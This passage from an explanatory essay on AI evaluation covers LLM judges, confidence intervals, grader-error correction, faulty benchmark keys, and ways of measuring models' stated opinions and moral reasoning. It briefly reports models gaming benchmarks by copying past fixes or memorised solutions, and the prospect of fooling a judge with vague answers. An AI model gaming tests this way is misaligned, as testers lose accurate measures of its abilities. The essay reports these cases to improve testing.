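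MATH answers are numbers or formulas, which are unusually easy to compare, so Chandak and colleagues also had people grade free-form answers to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of specialist science questions. Recent models that compared answers with the key agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. LLM judges without a key did worse, and over 80% of the errors by two of the strongest came from accepting wrong answers.

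The choice of method also affected the rankings of the 17 models that Chandak and colleagues compared. Some openly available models, such as R1-Distill Llama 70B on MMLU-Pro, fell in the rankings when they had to write their own answers, while several of OpenAI's models rose. Scores on GPQA-Diamond dropped by more than 20%, and the best model scored about 60%. The free-answer ranking is probably a better guide to which model will answer users' questions best, since users rarely supply four options.

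These results apply only to questions with a unique answer that a model can identify without the options. Removing the other questions cut the datasets by more than half and left a larger proportion of science and mathematics questions. The study also didn't test whether a model could fool the judge by giving a vague answer or several answers at once. The human graders used the stored answers too, because the subjects were so specialised. Their agreement with the LLM judges shows that the judges compare answers well, but it isn't evidence that the stored answers are correct.

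### Longer answers with marking guidance

Some objective questions need a paragraph-long answer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses questions whose answers are typically 100 to 400 words long. *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* (Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen) describes how AISI writes and grades them. AISI calls these questions "open-ended" because many different answers are valid, although experts can agree on what a correct answer must contain.

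Each question comes with guidance on what counts as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The question and guidance must match. If the guidance requires two items from a list of five but the question doesn't ask for two, a model that gives one good item loses marks for missing a requirement that wasn't stated. AISI usually has people or models try the questions, then revises the questions and guidance together, and repeats this two or three times. If the trial answers are hard to grade, the guidance probably needs work.

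An LLM judge then grades each answer C (correct), P (partially correct), I (incorrect) or N (no answer). Its instructions are to treat the guidance as complete and add no outside knowledge, but to accept different wording with the same meaning. The N grade separates refusals from mistakes. If a model refuses 40 of 200 questions and answers 120 correctly, it scores 60% on the whole set but 75% on the questions it attempted. The 60% measures how often a user gets a correct answer. The 75% is more informative about the model's knowledge, although it may be too high if the model refused the hardest questions.

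To check the judge, experts grade about 50 answers from each new system that is much more capable than earlier ones or comes from an unfamiliar family of models. AISI compares the experts' grades with the judge's using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. Alpha suits ordered grades because it can count a disagreement between C and P as less serious than one between C and I. For finished question sets, AISI typically gets values of 0.75 to 0.90. That is good agreement, but the remaining errors could affect some models more than others, so AISI also checks whether the judge grades particular systems more generously than the experts do. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen found no evidence that judges favoured their own answers.

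### How precise is an accuracy score?

Suppose a model answers 120 of 200 questions correctly, an accuracy of 60%. If the tester drew the questions at random from a large pool, another 200 would probably give a slightly different result. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For an accuracy a on n questions, it is

SE = √(a(1 − a) / n) = √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 0.035

or about 3.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 53% to 67%. Halving the standard error would take 800 questions.

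Asking each question several times reduces the standard error only to the extent that the model's results vary between attempts at the same question. AISI typically collects five answers per question and averages the grades. If the model had a 60% chance of success on every question, five attempts at each would reduce the standard error from 3.5 points to 1.5. But if it always succeeded on the same 120 questions and always failed on the other 80, repeating them would add no information about the pool, and the standard error would stay at 3.5. Most models fall between these extremes.

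When two models answer the same questions, their scores can be compared more precisely than if they had answered separate sets. Suppose one model scores 62% and another 58% on 200 questions, and their results differ on only 20, of which the first model gets 14 right and the second gets 6. The standard error of the 4-point difference is about 2.2 points. Treating the scores as if they came from separate sets of questions would give 4.9 points.

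### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

The calculation so far assumes every mark is right. An LLM judge will accept some wrong answers and reject some correct ones, but a tester who knows the judge's error rates can adjust the measured accuracy. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) both start from a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common something is from the results of an imperfect test.

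Let θ be the model's true accuracy. The grader accepts a share q₁ of the correct answers, known as its sensitivity, and rejects a share q₀ of the wrong ones, its specificity. The answers it accepts are therefore a mixture of correct answers and wrong answers that slipped through, and their share of all the answers is

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

With q₁ = 0.95, q₀ = 0.90 and a true accuracy of 60%, the grader accepts 0.95 × 0.60 = 57% of all the answers correctly and 0.10 × 0.40 = 4% by mistake, so the observed accuracy is 61%. Collecting the terms in θ gives p = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀), and solving for θ gives

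θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1) = (0.61 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.51 / 0.85 = 0.60

The two kinds of mistake nearly cancel in this case, but they wouldn't for a much better or worse model. With the same grader, a model with a true accuracy of 90% would score 86.5%, and one with a true accuracy of 20% would score 27%. The grader shrinks every difference in accuracy between models to 85% of its true size, so dividing the measured difference by 0.85 gives the true one.

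Dividing by 0.85 also magnifies the random error. The observed 61% has a standard error of √(0.61 × 0.39 / 200), or about 3.45 points, so the corrected 60% has a standard error of 3.45 / 0.85, or about 4.1 points. With a perfect grader, it would be about 3.5 points. The 4.1-point figure assumes that the tester knows the grader's error rates exactly, and having to estimate them would add more error.

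In practice the tester has to estimate those rates from a sample of answers that people have also graded. If the sample contains m₁ correct and m₀ wrong answers and is separate from the test, the approximate standard error becomes

SE = √( p(1 − p)/n + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ ) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

With 50 hand-graded answers, 30 of them correct, this comes to about 5.9 points. With a poor grader that accepted 70% of correct answers and rejected 60% of wrong ones, the divisor would be only 0.3, and the standard error would be almost 12 points even if the error rates were known. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the divisor is small. Improving the grader is then likely to help more than correcting its results.

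The paper also discusses a method that starts from the human grades. Suppose people accept 58% of the answers in a sample, while the judge accepts 60% of the same sample and 61% of the full test. In the simplest version, the tester adds the 1-point difference between the judge's two figures to the human figure, which gives 59%. A refined version first multiplies that difference by a weight chosen to reduce the random error.

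*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the Rogan-Gladen correction to a related task, judging whether two items from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 pairs with known labels, GPT-5.4 correctly identified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers used these rates to correct its results on 65,704 pairs and included the uncertainty in the rates in their confidence intervals. They acknowledge that the correction assumes the same error rates across all the pairs. For question answering, the equivalent assumption is that a judge has the same error rates on every model's answers. This is doubtful if a new model's wrong answers are more persuasive, so AISI has good reason to collect new expert grades.

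### Audits of answer keys and tests

None of this helps if the people who check the judge rely on the same faulty key. *Healthy LLMs?* (2025), which tests knowledge of UK public health guidance, shows how such faults lower the maximum score. Experts reviewed 800 of its multiple-choice questions and estimated that about 5.5% of the full set were invalid, usually because a second option was as good as the one in the key. A perfect model would have to guess between the two and would be marked wrong on about half of these questions, so the researchers put the maximum at about 97%. If the key had been wrong on all of these questions, a perfect model would have scored 94.5%.

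Hard benchmarks are especially prone to wrong answer keys because their builders select questions that models get wrong. Phan and colleagues, for example, sent a question to expert reviewers only if leading models had failed it. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, 50 with wrong keys, and the models can answer 80% of the other 950. The filter then keeps 190 sound questions. It also keeps all 50 faulty ones if the models answer them correctly, because the correct answers don't match the keys. The share of questions with wrong keys rises from 5% to 21%, and the reviewers have to find the errors among problems that few people can solve.

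In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited all 2,500 HLE questions. Outside experts checked each question, answer and explanation, several models attempted the question, and reviewers at Alibaba made the final decision. They passed 668 questions unchanged. For flawed questions that looked repairable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections, which produced 1,143 revised questions. Not all of these had wrong answer keys, since some revisions changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect the score. The remaining 689 questions are unresolved because the reviewers lacked the expertise or evidence to decide.

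On the text-only questions, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 33% to 43% after the corrections. Where the auditors had changed the question or key, it rose from 14% to 52%. The other reported models improved by similar amounts. If scores on the unchanged questions stayed the same, these figures imply that the auditors changed about a quarter of the text-only set. The gains may overstate the effect of the errors, because the auditors used the models' own answers to help identify suspicious questions. A wrong key that agreed with the models would have been harder to spot, so the audit was more likely to find errors that lowered their scores.

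It can be hard to tell a wrong answer key from an unclear question. One correction involved a question about how often a text-generation method accepts draft words when the same model both drafts and checks them. The original answer was "less than always", because of tiny numerical differences on real hardware. The auditors changed it to "always", which is the theoretical result. Either answer is defensible unless the question specifies theory or practice.

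A separate check found fewer errors, but still a substantial number. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 HLE physics questions that required several steps of reasoning and found that 16 had incorrect or physically impossible answers. The researchers had chosen the questions for another experiment, so the 16% error rate isn't an estimate for HLE as a whole.

FrontierMath had a similar problem, although expert mathematicians had written and vetted it. In a notice dated 11 May 2026 in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. For the new version, released on 12 June, Epoch AI corrected errors in 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12 problems, 42% in total. If the stored answers to all 147 had been wrong, a perfect model would have scored only 58% on the old version. The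 notice doesn't include the number of wrong answers.

Tests for code can fail in more ways than a one-word answer key can. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of a 500-problem version of SWE-bench that experts had already screened. OpenAI selected the 138 problems that its o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name the model couldn't have learned from the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description hadn't specified.

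The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which a strong model had often failed and where faults were likely to be common. OpenAI didn't audit the other 362. It found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the full benchmark, so a model that failed all of them could have scored at most about 84%. The best published score had reached 80.9%, which left little room to measure further progress.

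OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. Software agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher, who made the final decisions, classed 200 (27.4% of all public tasks) as broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and 249 (34.1%) were classed as broken. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, reports an audit of the whole set that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, a narrower fault than "broken".

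Faulty tests can raise a score as well as lower it. The best model had passed 80.3% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks, about 587. If 200 were broken, only 531 were sound, so it must have passed at least 56 broken ones. With the engineers' figure of 249, it must have passed at least 105. One explanation is that some broken tasks had tests lenient enough to accept incomplete solutions. The engineers gave this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

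Memorisation can also raise a score. In one SWE-bench Verified problem, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. It also reproduced the developers' original fix for another problem after being given a short hint. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions a more direct shortcut in SWE-bench Pro, where some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark for this reason.

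Errors in an answer key can rank a weaker model above a stronger one. If the key to a 200-question test has ten errors, a model that answers every question correctly scores 190, or 95%. A second model that was trained on the key reproduces all ten errors and gets two of the other questions wrong. It scores 198, or 99%, although only 188 of its answers are correct. Adding more questions of the same quality would reduce the standard error without correcting the ranking.

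### What can a tester conclude from an accuracy score?

A score of 60% on 200 questions means that the model's answers matched the key 120 times, under one set of instructions and one grader. If the questions are a random sample from a larger pool, the tester can also estimate the model's accuracy on that pool, with the margin of error calculated above. To claim that the model is good at physics or programming, the tester also needs evidence that the keys are right, that the questions cover the subject, and that the model didn't answer by recognising options or remembering solutions.

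Mechanical scoring can be reliable without being valid, as the mistyped key in the kidney example showed. The "get_annotation" tests would reject the same correct solutions on every run, because they partly measured whether a model could guess a function's name. Scoring only the final answer also gives a model credit when it reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning. Phan and colleagues encouraged question writers to change a question when they saw this happen, for instance by adding more options. They also thought a high HLE score would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed questions with checkable answers, but would not by itself suggest that a model could do research on its own.

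## What is measured when a model is asked what it thinks?

The question "Do you think waiting should count for more?" has no answer key, so a model's reply can't be marked right or wrong. But a tester can ask it 20 times and count the replies. If 14 are "yes", then "this model answers yes in about 70% of samples" is a factual claim that a second tester can check and may find false. How much the figure shows about the model depends on what the tester wants to claim.

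### Four claims of increasing strength

| Claim about the model | Evidence the tester needs |
|---|---|
| It produced this answer | A record of the reply, the exact prompt, the model version and the settings |
| It tends to produce this answer | Many replies to the same prompt, with the share for each option |
| It tends to do so however the question is worded | Similar shares across paraphrases, option orders and answer formats |
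| The answer reflects a disposition that also guides its conduct | Tasks in which the model has to choose or act, with results that its answers predict |

A screenshot of a reply shows only that the model produced it once. A thousand replies to the same prompt allow a precise estimate of how often the model gives each answer to that prompt, but the model may answer differently if the tester replaces "count for more" with "carry greater weight". Even a model that gives the same answer to every wording may still ignore waiting time when it ranks patients.

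### How to measure a tendency

The basic measure is the share of replies that choose each option. If 14 out of 20 replies are "yes", the standard error is about 10 percentage points, so the model's long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 90%. The share also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choice of each word is. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely word, so a model that gives "yes" a 51% probability and "no" 49% will answer "yes" nearly every time. A tester who wants to know what users see should use the same temperature that users have.

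Entropy condenses the shares into one number for how evenly the replies are spread:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of each option. It is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and 1 if two answers are equally common. A 70–30 split gives 0.88, and an 80–20 split gives 0.72.

The tester has to vary the wording to find out whether it matters. Suppose two models each answer 20 times under each of two wordings.

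| | "Yes", wording 1 | "Yes", wording 2 | Overall share | Average entropy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 14 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 70% | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Model Q | 19 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 70% | 0.64 | 0.76 |

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) defines the consistency score as 1 minus the average divergence between the answers to each wording and the answers to all wordings combined. When every wording has the same number of replies, the average divergence is the entropy of the combined answers minus the average entropy within each wording. For Model Q, the average divergence is 0.88 − 0.64 = 0.24.

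Only Model P's 70% describes its answers to both wordings. Model Q nearly always answers "yes" to one wording and answers "no" slightly more often than "yes" to the other. This 50-point gap is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, and a different pair of wordings could have given Model Q a quite different average. Model Q also has the lower average entropy, so a tester who looked only at entropy would think it the more decided of the two. Model P's equal counts are weaker evidence of consistency than they seem, because the standard error of the difference between its two wordings is about 14 points, and the test could easily have missed a real difference of 20 points.

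A model that always picks the first option will answer "yes" whenever "yes" comes first and never when it comes second. If each order is used equally often, it will answer "yes" 50% of the time and look undecided, although it may not be responding to the question at all.

### Clear and ambiguous moral cases

Scherrer and colleagues developed these measures for MoralChoice, a set of short moral scenarios with two possible actions each. In 687 clear cases, such as whether a driver should stop for a pedestrian, at least two of three annotators judged the same action clearly preferable. In 680 ambiguous cases, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother who wants to die, there are objections to both actions. The researchers put every case to 28 models in six forms (three templates, each with the actions in both orders) and collected 5 replies per form for the clear cases and 10 for the ambiguous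 ones.

Like the question about torturing a child, the clear cases are objective under the definition used here. They serve as a control, because a model's answers may be evenly split on an ambiguous case either because the case is finely balanced or because the model can't follow the instructions. Several of the smallest models were also uncertain about the clear cases. For three small OpenAI models, the cause was largely sensitivity to the template and the order of the actions, so their even splits on the ambiguous cases are weak evidence about moral judgement.

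Most models chose the commonsense action in the clear cases and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones. But seven models, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, typically favoured one action by roughly 80% to 20% in the ambiguous cases (their average entropy was about 0.7). GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 also tended to favour the same actions. For example, all four strongly preferred refusing to help the mother die. Scherrer and colleagues suspect that these preferences came from training on human feedback. However, their cut-off for consistency was only 0.6, which even Model Q would pass.

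Researchers still use the scenarios. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) measures the similarity of two AI agents by how often they choose the same action across all 1,367. This figure should be interpreted with care, because two agents that agreed on every clear case and chose at random on the ambiguous ones would still match about 75% of the time.

### Distance from people's answers

Researchers can also describe a model's answers by comparing them with those of a human population. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center had asked Americans. They compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the US public and with 60 groups within it, such as Democrats or people over 65. They read off the probability that each model assigned to each option, rather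 than sampling replies.

Survey options usually have an order, from "a great deal" to "not at all", and the measure takes this into account. The Wasserstein distance is the least total movement, in steps along the scale, that turns one set of shares into the other. With N options,

alignment = 1 − distance / (N − 1)

averaged over the questions. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale, a model that always picks the next option is one step away and scores 0.67, while one that always picks "not at all" is three steps away and scores 0.

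A model can score high by choosing answers at random. Suppose people split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% across the four options. A model that chooses at random scores 0.83, while one that always gives the most popular answer scores 0.67. Randomness may partly explain why ada, an early OpenAI model not trained on human feedback, scored higher than the later text-davinci-003 with every political and income group. On most questions, text-davinci-003 put more than 99% of the probability on one option, whereas people's opinions varied.

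Santurkar and colleagues found that each of the 60 groups was closer to the general public than any of the models was, and that OpenAI's models trained with human feedback leaned towards liberal, educated and wealthy people. A model can lean towards a group and still be far from it. Text-davinci-003 had a similarity score of 0.72 with liberals and 0.68 with conservatives, while ada, which leaned very slightly towards conservatives, scored 0.80 with liberals.

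A similar difficulty arises when researchers ask models to answer for different countries. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), the answers for all countries clustered near the middle of the scale on almost every cultural dimension. A country whose people happen to give middling answers would then look well represented, so the study adjusts its scores for this. A perfect match may not be desirable either. Santurkar and colleagues call their dataset a probe and warn developers against treating it as a benchmark to maximise, since a model that matched the public exactly would also reproduce its prejudices.

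### Repeated questions and related questions

In *Think Again!*, Kour, Nakash and colleagues (2025) measured models without comparing them to humans. Their survey covers 20 topics, from abortion to sport, with 12 to 38 questions each, and they asked each of ten models every question five times. On topics with two opposing sides, an answer scores from −1 for strong support of one side to +1 for strong support of the other, with neutral at 0. Reliability is 1 minus half the average difference between pairs of replies to the same question.

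The models scored between 0.82 and 0.99, depending on the prompt. If four of the five replies to a question are "agree" and one is "neutral", the difference is 0.5 in four of the ten possible pairs and 0 in the rest, which gives a reliability of 0.90. A model with that score could be shifting by one step in one of its five replies to every question. Instructing the models to reason before answering lowered reliability slightly in nine of the ten models.

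A model can answer the same question the same way each time and still take opposite sides on related questions. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest reliability, 0.99, but the lowest consistency within topics, 0.36. Kour and colleagues calculate this consistency as 1 minus the standard deviation of a model's average answers to the questions on a topic. They report that newer models take stronger positions and are less consistent, but the two findings aren't independent, because a model that switches sides scores lower when its positions are stronger. A model that is always neutral scores 1, one that alternates between "agree" and "disagree" scores 0.5, and one that alternates between "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" scores 0, although the last two switch sides equally often.

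### Do arguments change the answer?

People often form opinions after hearing arguments, and assistants that search the web read arguments before they reply. *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) tested how much these arguments change a model's answers. It used 107 contested issues from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website, ranging from gun control to whether golf is a sport, each worded in six neutral ways. Five models answered each wording 15 times with no arguments, and then again with one-sided, lopsided (three to one) or balanced sets of arguments. Four more models did the same for the ten issues on which the first five disagreed most.

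Without arguments, a model often took the same side of an issue almost every time it was asked. In 222 of the 575 combinations of model and issue, at least 95% of the replies across six wordings took the same side. Yet a few paragraphs of text could sharply change some models' answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on whether to take down historic statues, but it favoured removal in all its replies after reading only arguments for it, and opposed removal in 97% after reading only arguments against. Llama 3.1 405B opposed the Affordable Care Act, a US health insurance law, in every reply after reading only arguments against it, but in only 7% after the researchers added a single argument in favour.

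A change of this kind limits what a tester can predict from the original answer, because a model given search results may behave quite differently. It doesn't show that the original answer was an accident of wording, since a juror who listens to the evidence can also change position.

Triedman and Shmatikov combine the changes into an "open-mindedness" score, on which Grok 3 was 39% above the median model. The raw shares are easier to interpret than this score, because the paper's definition of it doesn't match its worked example. The definition uses the share of the most common answer, so a complete switch from 100% in favour to 100% against would add nothing to the score. The example uses the share in favour, so the same switch would count in full.

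### Refusals and neutral answers

Leaving out refusals changes the share of "yes" answers, just as it changes an accuracy score. If 20 replies consist of 6 "yes", 2 "no", 4 "neutral" and 8 refusals, then "yes" makes up 75% of the "yes" and "no" replies but only 30% of all replies, and refusal is the most common response. "Neutral" differs from a refusal because rating two positions as equally good is a view about them.

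In the MILLSTONE test, Claude Opus 4 refused to take a position in more than 30% of its replies on 19 issues, and in 83% on gun control. Each issue had 90 replies, so only about 15 could be used to estimate its stance on guns. The refusals disappeared when the prompt included any arguments, even balanced ones, so they were as sensitive to context as the stances were. The other models refused 0.2% of the time on average.

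Researchers handle refusals differently, and their choices affect the results. Santurkar and colleagues excluded refusals from the distance measure and reported them separately, with rates as low as 1% to 2% for models trained on human feedback. Scherrer and colleagues added an instruction that discouraged refusals and dropped any that remained. If a model gave no valid answer to a case in a particular template, they recorded a 50–50 split, which makes a firm refusal look like indecision. Kour and colleagues treated refusal as a separate answer when calculating reliability, but as neutral when measuring how strongly a model took sides. Each choice is defensible, but the scores mean different things, so testers should publish the counts for every kind of reply, including unusable ones.

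### Coherent preferences or effects of the format?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, claim that large models have value systems "in a meaningful sense". They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and required them to reply "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and combined the results, then tested whether a single scale of value could explain the choices. In their statistical model, each outcome has an average utility μ, which represents how much the model values it, and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistency. The probability of choosing x over y is

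P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

This scale predicted choices better for larger models. The largest models' preferences formed a cycle (x over y, y over z and z over x) in fewer than 1% of sampled triples. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce cycles in 25% of triples, so the choices clearly had structure. The researchers could also estimate the utilities from the models' internal activity, and did so more accurately in larger models.

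Some of the preferences were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Such exchange rates come from fitting a curve, utility = a ln(N) + b, to choices about different numbers of lives N. Because utility grows with the logarithm of N, a modest preference can produce a large ratio. In an invented example with a = 0.2 for both countries and variances of 0.5, a model that chose the Japanese group in 68% of comparisons between equal numbers would have an exchange rate of ten to one. Any such ratio should therefore be reported with the underlying choice shares.

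In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) repeated the comparison of lives from 11 countries, using GPT-4o. The model again ranked some countries above others when a four-point scale required a preference, but it chose "no preference" in every comparison when a five-point scale included that option. They conclude that such results largely reflect how the question is asked, and that reading them as biases in the model is risky.

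The neutral answers don't prove that GPT-4o values all lives equally. People with a prejudice may deny it when a polite option is available, and Mazeika and colleagues point out that the same model may deny such preferences if asked outright. A consistent ranking doesn't prove that the model cares about the difference, either. Someone who is indifferent between countries but has to choose might always take the one that comes first alphabetically. Their choices would never form a cycle, and a utility scale would fit them perfectly.

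The two sets of results can both be correct because they concern different kinds of stability. Mazeika and colleagues show that models' choices are coherent across many outcomes in one format, while Khan and colleagues show that choices can change when the format does. Khan and colleagues also put 180 survey questions to five models and reversed the order of the options, or asked for an option's number instead of its text. Answers often shifted by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between 15 countries. That comparison is somewhat too strict, since a national average smooths out the changes of mind of thousands of people, but a survey of models that aims to detect cultural differences needs errors smaller than those differences.

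The experiment with the neutral option covered only one model and one topic, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4o would also be neutral about parrots and property rights. Offering "no preference" in comparisons across all 500 outcomes would be a fairer test of the wider claim. Choosing it mainly for pairs with similar utilities would support the scale, while choosing it for almost every pair would suggest that the ranking is more like a way of breaking ties.

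### From answers to actions

A model's answer may not predict what it does, even if the answer stays the same in every format. Kour and colleagues warn that a model that states an anti-abortion view may not act on it when advising a user. They also found that models asked directly which side of a debate they aligned with often described themselves as less progressive than their answers to the detailed questions implied. This casts doubt on the models' self-descriptions, but it doesn't show how the models act, since both measurements are of what they say.

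Mazeika and colleagues came a little closer to measuring behavior by asking open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the outcome with their highest utility more than 60% of the time. This is good evidence that the preferences carry over to open-ended questions, although the choices were still hypothetical.

Khan and colleagues had models make simulated hiring decisions instead of asking them about their values. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and the models rated 600 pairs. If a model consistently favoured the collectivist letters, one could infer a preference that it had never stated. But these ratings were unstable too. The researchers tried rating letters together or separately, asking for reasons first, changing the number of points on the scale,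 and casting the model as a hiring manager, job applicant or career coach. Each change significantly altered the ratings on at least three of six cultural dimensions. Observing a model's choices therefore doesn't easily reveal its real preferences, and a tester has to vary the format of a task as much as the wording of a question.

For the kidney question, a tester could first record how often the model says that waiting time should count for more. In a separate conversation, the model would then rank the patients in 100 pairs, with no rule to follow, where one patient has waited longer and the other is a better tissue match. If the model says 90% of the time that waiting should count for more but ranks the longer-waiting patient first in only 30 pairs, its answer is a poor guide to its rankings. Agreement on this one question could be luck, because a model whose answers and choices were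 unrelated would still match on about half of all yes-or-no issues. The tester would need many issues, or several models with different stated views, to show that the answers predict the choices. The rankings would also have to hold when the instructions change, because a deployed model does much of its work under instructions from the company that uses it.

### Does the model think anything?

Researchers disagree about how to describe what they are measuring. Santurkar and colleagues use the phrase "LM opinions" for brevity, but say that models reflect the opinions of the people who helped make them and have none of their own. Mazeika and colleagues argue that coherent choices and matching internal representations are enough to say that a model has values.

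The case for taking a model's attitudes literally starts from how people attribute attitudes to one another. We can't observe a preference directly, so we infer it from what someone says and does. People's survey answers also change with wording and context. If a model's answers and actions formed a stable pattern that predicted new behaviour, it would be arbitrary to deny that it had a preference just because it is a machine.

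Sceptics can reply that a language model has learned to continue many people's writing and can imitate almost any of them. CivAI's *AI Opinions*, an online demonstration with answers from 20 models, notes that the same model answers differently depending on the role it is given. Readers can predict, and agree on, how Sherlock Holmes would answer a question without supposing that he thinks anything. On this view, a stable pattern of answers may belong to the character the model has learned to play.

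The counts of a model's answers, their spread, their stability across wordings and their distance from a population's answers are the same whether or not the model holds opinions. So is any finding about whether those answers predict its choices in a task. The dispute is over what to call the pattern and whether anyone holds the opinion. A report can stay neutral by stating that "the model answered yes in 28 of 40 replies, 14 under each wording", whereas "the model believes that waiting should count for more" assumes that the model holds the opinion.

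## How can an answer about what should be done be judged when experts disagree?

Suppose one model recommends giving a kidney to patient A because A has waited twice as long, and a queue is unfair if waiting hardly counts. Another recommends patient B because kidneys are scarce, so doctors should place each one where it will last longest. A transplant surgeon could think both answers well argued, and a careless answer could also favour either patient. A grader can therefore assess the verdict, which is the patient the model picks, separately from the quality of the argument for it.

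### From matching verdicts to assessing reasons

*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that tested language models' moral competence between 2020 and 2025. All but one assessed the models' verdicts, and 52 compared them with a reference standard, such as the majority view of crowdworkers or the judgement of experts. Only 27 assessed the quality of the models' reasoning, nearly always by asking people to rate it.

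Snoswell and colleagues think researchers should change these priorities. They start from what the philosopher John Rawls called reasonable pluralism, the idea that reasonable people can know the facts and still disagree on most complex moral problems. A tester who wants an answer key must combine people's judgements by some rule. Different rules produce different keys, and there is no neutral way to choose a rule. The combined judgements can also be inconsistent even when each person's judgements are consistent.

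Suppose three doctors agree that patient A should get the kidney only if A has the stronger claim in fairness and patient B's better match would make little medical difference.

| | A has the stronger claim in fairness? | The match makes little difference? | So who gets the kidney? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | Yes | Yes | A |
| Doctor 2 | Yes | No | B |
| Doctor 3 | No | Yes | B |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | B |

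Each doctor is consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two reasons for choosing A, and a majority also chooses B. Graders would mark "A" wrong if the answer key came from the doctors' votes on the verdict, but right if it came from their votes on the reasons.

Snoswell and colleagues propose asking whether a model is reasonable, rather than whether it gives a single right answer. They want its verdicts to fall within an acceptable range, its justifications to be adequate, its treatment of similar cases to be consistent, and its mistakes to be understandable. People can cooperate with someone who meets these conditions, even if they disagree, because they can predict how that person will respond to a reason. The survey found ten papers that checked whether verdicts fell within an acceptable range and 28 that checked consistency.

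*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy et al., 2026) supports the same change with an analogy from mathematics. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would reproduce their common errors, such as saying that the ball in the bat-and-ball puzzle costs 10p. Predicting people's moral verdicts is likewise different from reasoning well about morality. The analogy is limited, because nobody can prove an answer about the kidney the way a mathematician can prove that the ball costs 5p.

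### Whose standard of good reasoning?

One objection is that a score for reasoning also depends on the grader's values, because the grader has to decide which facts an answer should have picked out as important. Someone who wants each kidney to provide as many years of life as possible may regard A's long wait as a distraction, while someone who cares most about equal treatment may think an answer that barely mentions it has neglected a central fact. Snoswell and colleagues accept that there are many good theories of moral reasoning and no definitive way to choose among them. They suggest breaking a justification into steps, comparing the model with experts at each step, and using several theories.

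The objection applies less to some parts of the assessment than to others. Graders with opposite values can agree that an answer misstated the waiting times, contradicted itself or ignored the strongest argument for the other patient. They are more likely to differ over whether it gave waiting enough weight. A tester can measure how much graders' preferences affect their marks by asking them in advance which patient they would choose. If those who favour A give the case for A an average of 8 and the case for B an average of 6, and those who favour B do the reverse, their preferences are affecting their marks. Checking verdicts against an answer key doesn't avoid the problem, because the key reflects the values of whoever wrote it, and this method gives no credit for a good argument for the other side.

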